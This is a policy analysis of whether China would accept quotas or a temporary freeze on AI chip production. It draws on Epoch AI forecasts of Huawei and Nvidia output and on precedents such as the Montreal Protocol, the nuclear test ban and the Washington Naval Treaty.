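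Beijing could still use the targets in negotiations, as a measure of what it would give up. Washington could reply that a treaty shouldn't compensate China for output it lacks the machines to produce. A schedule closer to what China's machines can produce would be easier to defend, but the two governments would then be arguing again about scanners and passes per wafer.

Beijing would at least have little trouble dividing a quota at home. Nikkei's sources said central and local governments already help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets, with Huawei first and Cambricon, another AI chip designer, second.

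### Better chips from the same wafers

SMIC can grow by fitting more transistors on each wafer as well as by making more wafers. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin processors, fits about 224 million. SMIC's planned N+4 should reach about 137 million. Moving from N+3 to N+4 would give China 21% more transistors per wafer, about as much as one year of growth under the 20% schedule. Going from N+3 to N3P's density would be worth about as much as doubling the quota.

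An equal share of the wafers would therefore give China much less than an equal share of the computing power. If both sides had equal yields, China would need two-thirds of the wafers to make as many transistors as its rivals. At the 2026 rates of 9.5 H100-equivalents per wafer for China and 88 for its rivals, it would need 90% of the wafers to match their computing power. If neither side improved on those rates, China's 177,000 wafers in 2030 under the parity schedule would give it just under 10% of the combined computing power.

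Both sides would improve. Epoch expects TSMC's process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's for the rest of the decade, so density alone would not widen the ratio. The rest of Nvidia's lead comes from chip design and faster progress through generations. Epoch forecasts that the gap per chip will widen from 6.75 to 17.5 times by next year, which implies that Nvidia's chips improve by a factor of about 2.6 in one generation, with roughly the same area of computing silicon. AI customers are also moving to still denser processes, and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reports the scale of TSMC's expansion of the newest one. A quota that counted only wafers would not limit any of this growth.

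The 17.5-fold gap may be an overestimate, because Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, with yearly upgrades until 2029. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 960 at twice the 950's performance and the 970, due in 2028, at four times the 950's. If the 960DT arrives on time and meets that specification, Nvidia's lead per chip next year would be about ninefold.

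Negotiators could limit these gains by weighting each wafer by its transistor density. A plain weighting would hurt China too, because SMIC would have to make 18% fewer wafers when it moved to N+4. Negotiators could instead set a common threshold at the density of N3P and add no extra weight below it. TSMC's customers would then get fewer wafers with each further increase in density, while SMIC could nearly double its density without giving up any wafers. SMIC could achieve only part of that increase without EUV machines, and the rule would still not count improvements in chip design.

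### Larger packages and stacked logic

Most of Huawei's planned improvement depends on packaging. Epoch expects the 950 and 960 to use N+3 and the 970 to use N+4, so density can supply only about a fifth more performance in a plan that calls for four times as much. Huawei would have to get most of the rest by putting larger dies, or more of them, into each package.

Under a wafer cap, using more silicon in each processor would improve individual processors far more than China's total computing power. If a 970 had four times the performance of a 950, and higher density provided 21% more performance per unit of silicon, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon. The same wafers would then make less than a third as many processors, and total computing power would rise by only 21%. Better chip design could raise the total further, but bigger packages alone could not.

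Packaging can also raise the total by letting Huawei use smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes combining packaging with smaller dies as a possible route to reasonable yields and large volumes. Suppose Huawei replaced the 950's two 400 mm² dies with four of 200 mm². At the defect density assumed for SMIC, 62% of the smaller dies would work instead of 38%, and a wafer would supply enough for 47 processors instead of 27. If a fifth of two-die packages fail, and failures rise with the number of dies, the gain shrinks from 74% to about 39%. Connections between the dies would also take up some area. Even so, smaller dies could raise output nearly as much as two years of 20% increases in Huawei's quota.

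Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei expects its high-end chips to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It is starting with phone processors, and Epoch expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030. For the 2026 Kirin phone chip, Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, TechInsights finds little new in the idea and points to problems with cost, heat and design software.

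The density figure divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. A wafer quota would cover the silicon in both, so stacking would not give Huawei twice as many transistors per wafer. It could make the chips faster and more efficient, because signals travel shorter distances.

Stacking could also waste many working dies. If a factory bonds two whole wafers before testing them, a stack works only when both dies do. For 400 mm² dies with a 38% yield, about 14% of stacks would work, so two wafers would supply about 21 working pairs instead of 54. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, which is slower.

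### China's terms under the ozone treaties

China has already accepted a supply limit that allowed it to grow first. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foams. China did not join until June 1991, a year after the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries.

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave ten extra years to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person. Rich countries had to freeze CFC use at its 1986 level in 1989 and end almost all of it by 1996. China had to freeze its consumption from July 1999 at its 1995 to 1997 average or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. It then had to cut consumption from that baseline by 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007, and stop in 2010. Article 10 created the Multilateral Fund to pay "all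 agreed incremental costs" of compliance, and Article 5 acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply depends on that money and on technology transfer.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to HFCs, refrigerant gases that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. China accepted it in June 2021. The amendment sets a country's HFC baseline by adding part of its baseline for HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants, to its recent HFC levels.

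| Kigali terms | China | Most developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Years used for the HFC average | 2020–2022 | 2011–2013 |
| Addition from the HCFC baseline | 65% | 15% |
| First limit | Freeze in 2024 | 10% cut in 2019 |
| Final limit | 80% cut in 2045 | 85% cut in 2036 |

China had room to grow because of both the later years and the larger addition. The negotiators chose years that were four to six years away, so Chinese companies could lawfully expand in the meantime, and their government had a reason to let them. India and some other countries got even later years, 2024 to 2026, with a freeze in 2028. If China received special terms, other countries that want a chip industry would probably cite that example.

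A similar formula for chips could add a fraction of the wafers SMIC uses for phone processors, since the same lines could make AI chips. The estimated 12,600 phone wafers a month come to about 151,000 a year. Adding 65% of that to Huawei's 93,000 AI wafers would give a baseline of 191,000, almost exactly what the 20% schedule reaches in 2030. The parallel is imperfect because the treaty was phasing out HCFCs and HFCs were replacing them, while people will keep buying phones.

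The schedules differ more in where they lead. Under both ozone agreements, China could grow for some years but then had to make deep cuts like everyone else, with substitutes available and foreign money to help pay. No substitute for AI chips exists, and Beijing wants room to grow so that it can end up with more of them. A refrigerant factory also gives its owner no military advantage if the treaty collapses, so rich countries could accept China building more such factories.

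### Joining, building up and leaving

The main objection to room to grow is that a country might join, build up an AI chip supply chain and then withdraw, which Scher and colleagues consider especially worrying in the notes to their draft agreement. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many more. The draft therefore presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved, but requires the Executive Council to reach consensus before any transfer of equipment to make them.

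Under the draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. For China, this would mean dismantling SMIC's advanced lines. A government that had decided its supreme interests required it to leave would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also suggest locks that would disable new chips unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences. The locks might work on chips made under the treaty, but a factory could leave them out of chips made after withdrawal.

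Room to grow would add less to this danger than it seems if it consisted only of more AI wafers. At the middle estimate of 35,000 a month, China's advanced lines can already process 420,000 wafers a year, more than twice what any of the three schedules allows in 2030. SMIC could use the extra quota by making fewer phone chips, without building anything. If China left the treaty and switched all those lines to AI chips, it could make about 4 million H100-equivalents a year at 2026 rates, provided it had enough memory. The first chips would be ready about five months after the wafers entered production, based on the delay Epoch assumes in its model.

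The greater danger is capacity that the quota does not count. China could build advanced lines for phone and car chips that process hundreds of thousands of wafers a month, stay within its AI quota, and convert the lines to AI chips after leaving the agreement. CXMT could likewise expand its HBM lines if the quota covered only logic wafers. Any form of room to grow would be safer with separate limits on advanced logic and HBM capacity.

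Of the six forms, a date for parity creates the worst incentive, because China would have good reason to stay until 2030, when its quota stopped rising, and much less reason afterwards. A rising share of a constant total would shrink the other side's production. If TSMC dismantled the lines this left idle or converted them to other products, Nvidia would take longer to respond to a Chinese withdrawal. An automatic yearly increase is safer than either if the increases are modest and each one requires inspectors to certify the previous year. A fixed exempt minimum adds little risk because it doesn't grow, and a review clause adds little because the other parties can refuse.

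Freedom to improve chips is harder to judge. Improvements require no new production lines, but nobody can confiscate what engineers have learned. In one hypothetical scenario, SMIC cuts the share of defective dies in its 910C-sized test case from 80% to 40% and moves to N+4, while Huawei switches to 200 mm² dies.

Before packaging losses, each wafer would then provide nearly three times the computing power of a current 950 wafer, a slightly larger gain than Nvidia got from one generation. After a withdrawal, the improvement would apply to every advanced line China had, raising the 4 million H100-equivalents a year to nearly 12 million.

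The same objection applies to the United States and its partners, whose factories get about nine times as much computing power from each wafer as China's do. If the treaty collapsed, they could also return to full production, and they would gain more from it. That should discourage China from leaving while the gap remains wide, but any room to grow that works as Beijing hopes would narrow the gap.

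## Whether a freeze would leave China better off than no agreement

Beijing would judge a quota against what China and its rivals would produce without one, and it could compare either China's output or China's share of the world total. A freeze at 2026 levels could not raise China's output in any year, but it could raise China's share, because until about 2028 it would probably hold Nvidia back far more than Huawei.

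### The comparison for 2028

Suppose that from January 2027 a freeze limited the computing power of the chips each company made per year to its 2026 level. Epoch AI forecasts that without a freeze, Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Huawei just under 1 million if it had only Chinese-made HBM.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | 3.7% |
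| 2028 with a freeze | Up to 0.88 million | 23 million | Up to 3.7% |
| 2028 without a freeze | 1 million | 100 million | 1% |

The freeze would cut Huawei's 2028 output by about a tenth and Nvidia's by more than three-quarters. Without a freeze, Huawei would have to make 3.8 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to keep its 2026 share.

The fall from 4% to 1% overstates China's decline, because the two figures count different chips. The 2026 figure includes processors with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, while the 2028 figure includes only those with Chinese HBM. When Epoch counts only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Nvidia's lead shrinks from nearly 200 times to about 100 times. Huawei's share falls in the table partly because its stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out, and partly because the forecast leaves out slower memory, which Huawei could keep using.

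Huawei may also lack the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make all the chips a cap would allow. If output based on Chinese HBM grows at a constant percentage rate from about 0.12 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 1 million in 2028, it will reach 0.35 million in 2027. Huawei could then leave more than half of its quota unused that year, and China's whole benefit from the freeze would come from Nvidia making fewer chips.

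That benefit would be smaller if the freeze limited wafers instead of computing power. Nvidia could still improve its chips, and one generation of improvement at its recent pace would raise its output from the same wafers to about 60 million H100-equivalents. SMIC's next process would raise Huawei's output by about a fifth. Huawei's share would be just under 2%, which is more than without a freeze but half of what a cap on computing power would preserve.

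The advantage of a freeze for China also shrinks in terms of memory bandwidth. Epoch expects Huawei's bandwidth output from Chinese HBM to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei has about 5% of the two companies' combined bandwidth in 2026, so a freeze would preserve only a slightly larger share.

### What a longer freeze would cost

Chinese memory production could grow very quickly after 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The table below uses the midpoint of 15 million and assumes a constant growth rate between forecast years.

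| Year | Huawei without a freeze | Huawei with a freeze | Output given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.35 million | 0.35 million | None |
| 2028 | 1 million | 0.88 million | 0.1 million |
| 2029 | 3.9 million | 0.88 million | 3 million |
| 2030 | 15 million | 0.88 million | 14 million |

Huawei would lose about 0.1 million H100-equivalents in total under a two-year freeze and 17 million under a four-year freeze. The four-year total relies on a rough calculation for 2030 that depends on an unreleased chip and a very large expansion of memory production, so the actual loss could be much lower. But Beijing is paying for that expansion and presumably expects some of it to happen.

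Whether a long freeze would also reduce China's share depends on Nvidia's output, which Epoch does not forecast for 2030. If Nvidia's output stayed at 100 million after 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 without a freeze would be 11% to 15%, three or four times what the freeze would preserve. If Nvidia kept doubling its output every year, as it roughly does in the forecast to 2028, Huawei's share would be about 3% to 4%, and the freeze would make little difference to it. Huawei's share would be the same with or without the freeze if Nvidia's output grew by about 80% to 120% a year. In the optimistic scenario, a long freeze would certainly leave China with much less computing power than no freeze, but it might not reduce China's share.

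### Assumptions more favourable to China

The forecast of 1 million for 2028 leaves out several things that would help China. The table adds them one at a time, keeping Nvidia at 100 million.

| Assumption added | China's output in 2028 | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 1% |
| Other Chinese designers | 1.5 million | 1.5% |
| 1.5 million Huawei chips with slower memory | 3 million | 2.9% |
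| Faster Huawei roadmap | 3.8 million | 3.7% |
| Ascend 970 replaces the 960 for all of 2028 | 9.3 million | 8.5% |

With the other designers included, China makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a freeze would preserve a share of 4.6%. To have the same share in 2028 without a freeze, China would need to make 4.8 million, and only the last row of the table reaches that number.

Epoch assumes that in 2028 Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT makes. That leaves about a third of Chinese HBM for other designers, enough for 0.5 million H100-equivalents if they use it as efficiently as Huawei does.

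The slower-memory row assumes twice as many such processors as Huawei planned for 2026, each with the computing power of an H100. Huawei will launch an Ascend 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR, like the 950PR, doesn't use HBM, it could be the processor this row assumes.

The last two rows come from the faster roadmap that Huawei announced in September 2026. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026), Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the older plan. If the improvement is spread evenly across both generations, the 960 would be about a third faster than previously planned. A full year of 970 production would add much more, but Huawei would have to bring that chip forward too and avoid using more memory in each one. Part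 of the improvement also applies only to lower-precision calculations, which H100-equivalents do not count. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia in total computing power until 2030. The main forecast in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, listed as updated on the same day, still has Huawei's 2028 output at around 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could close the gap, but it would be expensive. Epoch estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents. Keeping its 2026 share by smuggling alone would take nearly three times the domestic supply, which would cost more than $11 billion.

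Beijing's expansion targets would also be enough on paper, since a fivefold increase in AI wafers by 2028 would give Huawei 4.4 million H100-equivalents at 2026 rates, slightly more than it needs to keep its share. But Chinese HBM would cover less than a quarter of them, and SMIC may not get the equipment in time. Sought-after equipment usually takes 16 to 24 months to deliver, so machines ordered in December 2026 would arrive between April and December 2028. Even if SMIC installed them instantly, their first chips would be ready between September 2028 and May 2029, allowing five months from starting a wafer to finishing a processor. Any large increase before then would have to come from equipment that SMIC already has or ordered earlier.

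Equipment shortages also affect Nvidia's suppliers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that supply chains for AI chips cannot grow fast enough to meet demand. If Nvidia reached only 50 million in 2028, China could keep its share with 2.4 million, which is less than the figure in the third row of the table. Nvidia's forecast is not extravagant, though, because it implies growth of 2.1 times a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold has recently grown about 2.5 times a year.

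Without an agreement, China could also import chips, and Washington has considerable control over that supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Allowing sales of Nvidia's B30A would greatly shrink that advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. Freer American chip sales would therefore reduce China's need for a freeze.

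Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that, without any agreement, China will own around 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, up from about 11%. That share includes imported chips. The 11% is based on electrical power, which overstates China's position because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. Even so, the forecast shows that reasonable analysts disagree about whether China's share would rise or fall, especially after 2028.

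### The case for accepting a short freeze

These figures suggest a reason for Beijing to accept a freeze. Without an agreement, China's share of new computing power will probably shrink until 2028. If Beijing cares about its position relative to the United States, it should welcome a limit that hurts Nvidia a lot and Huawei only a little. The freeze could end before Chinese memory production starts to grow quickly.

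This argument is an inference from the projections, and no Chinese official or published author is known to have made it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes a similar argument for the United States, that it has a large enough lead to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. Both arguments could be right, since the American one depends on who owns the most chips now and the Chinese one on who would add the most over the next two years.

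Beijing would first have to believe the forecasts, which its state media contradict. In September, Xiang Ligang told Ma that Chinese chip technology had begun catching up with world-class standards in most areas. A year earlier, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions.

People who buy or supply the chips sound less confident. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that he expected computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, the *Economic Observer* reports. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, describes Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". Some of the public optimism is probably meant for investors and foreign governments, so it is weak evidence of what planners think. But a planner can accept that 2027 and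 2028 will be difficult, still expect to do well in 2030, and therefore want a short freeze or none.

Beijing also knows more than any outside forecaster about SMIC's yields, Huawei's unused dies and the memory China can still obtain. If China's position is better than Epoch's forecast, Beijing would have good reason to refuse. Washington would therefore take Beijing's willingness to sign as a sign that the shortage was real, and some American officials might then prefer to keep the pressure on.

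It is less clear that Beijing values its relative position enough to prefer a freeze to no agreement, though a government worried about military power would. Parrack argues that as AI improves, more computing power increasingly means more AI researchers and workers, including in the armed forces if needed. On that view, China would benefit a lot from 77 million fewer H100-equivalents for Nvidia's customers in 2028.

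Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, however, finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because their resources are limited and partly because of Beijing's priorities. If the main goal is to spread AI through the Chinese economy, absolute chip output matters more. A freeze would not give China any more chips, and domestic demand would keep growing.

Chinese companies also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a forecast that this would rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A freeze on Nvidia would make that computing power scarcer and more expensive, but Beijing would lose less because the American rule of November 2026 has already restricted much of it.

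The hardest condition to meet is that China's rivals would really stop. Under the freeze, Nvidia would give up several hundred times as much computing power in 2028 as Huawei would, while customers want more chips than the industry can make. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A company with that view could support a freeze that preserved the American lead, but not one that mainly stopped the lead from growing.

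Some American think tanks are interested in slowing the development of advanced models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss it at their September talks. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that Washington must seriously seek matching restraint from Beijing. But slower model development would not in itself reduce chip production. If American companies trained new models less often while Nvidia's output rose to 100 million, China's share would fall just as it would without an agreement.

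Nvidia's output would at least be easier for Beijing to check than Huawei's would be for Washington, because TSMC alone makes nearly all of Nvidia's wafers. But Beijing would need Taiwan's cooperation, which raises political problems of its own.

### The chips that already exist

A production freeze would not affect existing chips, and the United States has far more of them than China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. Wang gives a similar ratio of about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

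ChinaTalk tried to count China's share chip by chip, and reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

Only about a third of China's stock of AI chips came from Chinese designers, so China's share of the world's stock is larger than its share of production. A freeze at 2026 production levels would lower its share of the stock.

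A rough calculation shows how much a freeze would change China's position compared with no agreement. Adding Huawei's and Nvidia's 2026 output to ChinaTalk's cumulative total of 20 million gives a stock of about 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The calculation assumes that 10% of this stock is in China, no chips wear out and China imports no more. It also assumes that the other Chinese designers keep making chips alongside Huawei, and that Nvidia's output without a freeze would be about 48 million H100-equivalents in 2027.

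| | China's share of installed computing power |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10% |
| End of 2028 with a freeze | 7% |
| End of 2028 without a freeze | 3% |

A two-year freeze would prevent more than half of the decline in China's share. If the freeze continued until all the older chips had worn out, China's share would approach its share of frozen production, which is less than 5%. Beijing would be accepting a slower decline, which is harder to defend at home than a steady position.

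Existing chips would also matter more during a freeze, because new production would add less to the stock. With production frozen at 2026 levels, Huawei and Nvidia would increase the stock by about 54% in the first year, whereas without a freeze they would more than double it. If better software made the same hardware more capable during the freeze, the United States would get most of the benefit.

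The gap is also wide at individual sites, which matters for training the largest models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest data centres has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. If a few sites like Colossus 2 were enough to develop an AI system that gave its owner a decisive advantage, a limit on new chips would come too late to help China.

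That possibility is the strongest reason for Beijing to reject a freeze that covers only production. The reason is weaker if the important advances are several years away, because AI chips wear out and most of the current stock would be gone by then. It is also weaker if AI's value comes mainly from serving millions of users, which takes a steady supply of new chips.

### Whether the freeze would end on time

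The argument for China accepting the freeze holds only if it ends around the end of 2028. The US government would have more reason to extend it at that point, because China would lose more with each further year. Huawei would lose about 3 million H100-equivalents if the freeze were extended to 2029, and another 14 million if it were extended to 2030. Nvidia would lose far more in absolute terms, so American companies would press for an end to the freeze, but a government focused on China might overrule them.

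Beijing would probably want a fixed expiry date that no party could extend alone, but it might doubt that this would be enough. Once the inspectors and rules were in place, the United States could threaten new export controls if China refused an extension. China could threaten to leave the agreement and start its unused production lines, so both governments would have leverage.

What the two countries could build during the freeze matters almost as much as its length. If the freeze limited only chip output, SMIC could spend the two years taking delivery of equipment and CXMT could expand its HBM lines. China would then resume production near the level it would have reached without a freeze. But TSMC and the foreign memory makers could prepare in the same way, and Nvidia's output might jump towards 100 million soon after the freeze ended. China would have a smaller gap for two years but would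 still have to deal with the gap afterwards.

If the freeze also stopped construction, both sides would restart from roughly where they were in 2026. That would delay Nvidia's growth by two years, but also the memory expansion that China's best hopes for 2030 depend on. China would therefore do best under a freeze that allowed new memory plants but not new logic fabs, and the United States would have good reason to resist such a freeze.

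## What China has done when asked to accept unequal limits

China is not known to have received a proposal to cap its chip production, so the best evidence of how it would respond is how it has responded to other limits. It has refused to discuss reducing its nuclear arsenal while its rivals have much larger ones, and it stopped taking part in an international forum on excess steel capacity. But it signed a nuclear test ban after conducting far fewer tests than the United States, and it has accepted trade limits that other countries did not face.

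### Nuclear arms talks

China has resisted three-way nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia since 2020. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States wants any successor to include China. On 6 February, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, the US official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a new agreement would have to address the "breakout growth" of Chinese stockpiles.

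Beijing says it stays out of nuclear disarmament talks because it has far fewer warheads than Washington or Moscow. At the start of 2025, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate, China had about 600, the United States 3,700 and Russia 4,300. In October 2026 President Trump said he was discussing denuclearisation with China and Russia. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China's forces were of a completely different order of magnitude, and that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

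In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the ministry's head of arms control, said China would join the day after the United States came down to China's level, though he added that he knew this would not happen. This was more a debating point than an offer, but the condition he named was parity, which in chips would require Nvidia to cut its computing output by 96%. The institute's estimate of China's arsenal nearly doubled in the five years to 2025.

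China's refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because Washington is not known to have proposed a specific limit on China's warheads. In its statement on the end of New START, the Arms Control Association found no indication that the Trump administration had proposed arms control talks to Beijing since returning to office in 2025, and recommended bilateral talks instead of three-way ones.

China does discuss nuclear risks. It held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on reducing arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the same meeting Xi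 called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons "over time", according to Xiong's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Beijing can endorse that goal because it would hold every country to the same limit of zero.

### Material for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce either for weapons. China reportedly stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1987 and plutonium around 1990, but it has never declared a moratorium. At the August 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it opposed a call for one.

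China's official position is that countries should negotiate a binding treaty on fissile material, and that separate moratoriums without agreed definitions or verification are no substitute. Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist who has studied China's production of this material, says another reason for China to avoid a moratorium is that it might need more warheads, and therefore more plutonium, if American missile defences improved.

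With its production lines idle, China would have lost no output under a moratorium, but it would have given up the option of restarting them while holding much less material than its rivals. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that China has about 3 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and that the United States keeps about 38 tonnes available for weapons.

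A freeze on chip production would create a similar problem, since it would leave the larger American stock of chips in use. Unlike a moratorium, it would include inspections and bind China's rivals at the same time. These terms would answer Beijing's official objection but not the one Zhang describes.

### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China had carried out 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. More tests give weapons designers more data, so a permanent ban preserved an American and Russian advantage.

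China kept testing nuclear weapons during negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, despite international protests, and finished the tests it wanted before signing. It set off its last device on 29 July 1996. It wanted on-site inspections to require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, but settled for 30 votes. It also gave up its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions in return for a possible review ten years after the treaty takes effect.

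The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that material rewards are a poor explanation for why China signed the treaty, and that Beijing cared about its standing. Most developing countries wanted the treaty, and China did not want to be the country that blocked it. A wafer quota would put less of this pressure on Beijing, because few developing countries have asked for one and many want more computing power.

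The test ban was also easier to accept than a frozen share would be. It set the same limit for everyone, so the text did not need to include a ratio of 45 to 1,030. China could still build as many warheads as it liked from designs it had already tested, whereas a chip freeze would restrict production.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, and China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing nuclear weapons in secret (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). If the accusation is true, China has accepted less restraint than its signature suggests.

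### Steel and textiles

China was the largest steel producer, so any cuts would have fallen mainly on China. At their September 2016 summit in Hangzhou, G20 leaders called for a Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, which began work that December with a three-year term. The forum compared members' data on capacity and subsidies and recommended reforms, but had no power to set quotas.

In October 2019 most members wanted to extend the forum's term. China opposed this and stopped taking part when the term ended, while others carried on. Chinese officials said that the forum had completed its task and that China had already cut more than 150 million tonnes of capacity, more than any other member.

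Over the same three years, China's steel output rose from about 800 million tonnes to nearly 1 billion. Both claims can be true, because closing idle plants does not reduce output. Some of the closed furnaces were also illegal, and their output had never appeared in official statistics. Inspectors who relied on declared capacity would have the same trouble with Huawei-linked fabs. The episode is poor evidence about quotas, since nobody proposed one, but it suggests that Beijing resists lasting foreign scrutiny of its industrial policy even when the commitments are weak.

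Limits on textiles are a better precedent for a production quota. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted a special rule that let other members limit growth in their imports of Chinese textiles to 7.5% a year until the end of 2008. In June 2005 China and the European Union instead agreed to limit import growth for ten types of product to between 8% and 12.5% a year, depending on the product, until the end of 2007.

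China thus accepted numerical limits that did not apply to other members of the organisation. The alternative was stricter limits that the EU could impose alone. The agreed limits rose every year and had an end date. However, they covered exports to one market, and clothing has little military value.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap many of them and fix the size of their fleets in proportion to existing strength. On 6 February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty limiting the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio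 of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 each.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, because its naval planners believed that with 70% they could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The delegations also argued about the baseline. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done, while the Japanese wanted to count only finished ones, which would have given Japan a larger share. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that its delegates had permission to settle for 60%.

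In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, though Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Without such bases, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so 60% of the tonnage could still give Japan the advantage in its own waters. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, although the other two powers kept extra ships to compensate. Japan also saved money when its navy was taking about a third of government spending.

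Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, believed that Japan could not win a building race against the United States. Without a treaty, the ratio would probably have become worse for Japan than 5:3. Sadao Asada's history *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) describes how he overruled naval officers who regarded a 70% ratio as the minimum for national security. Katō's reasoning closely resembles the case for China accepting a short freeze on chips while Nvidia is growing fastest.

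The officers who lost that argument gained control of the navy in the early 1930s. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. It gave Japan parity in submarines and 70% of the American tonnage in some other classes, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. The Japanese government signed over the objections of the naval general staff, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. Japan's occupation of Manchuria from 1931 worsened its relations with the other powers.

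During talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three navies. The United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

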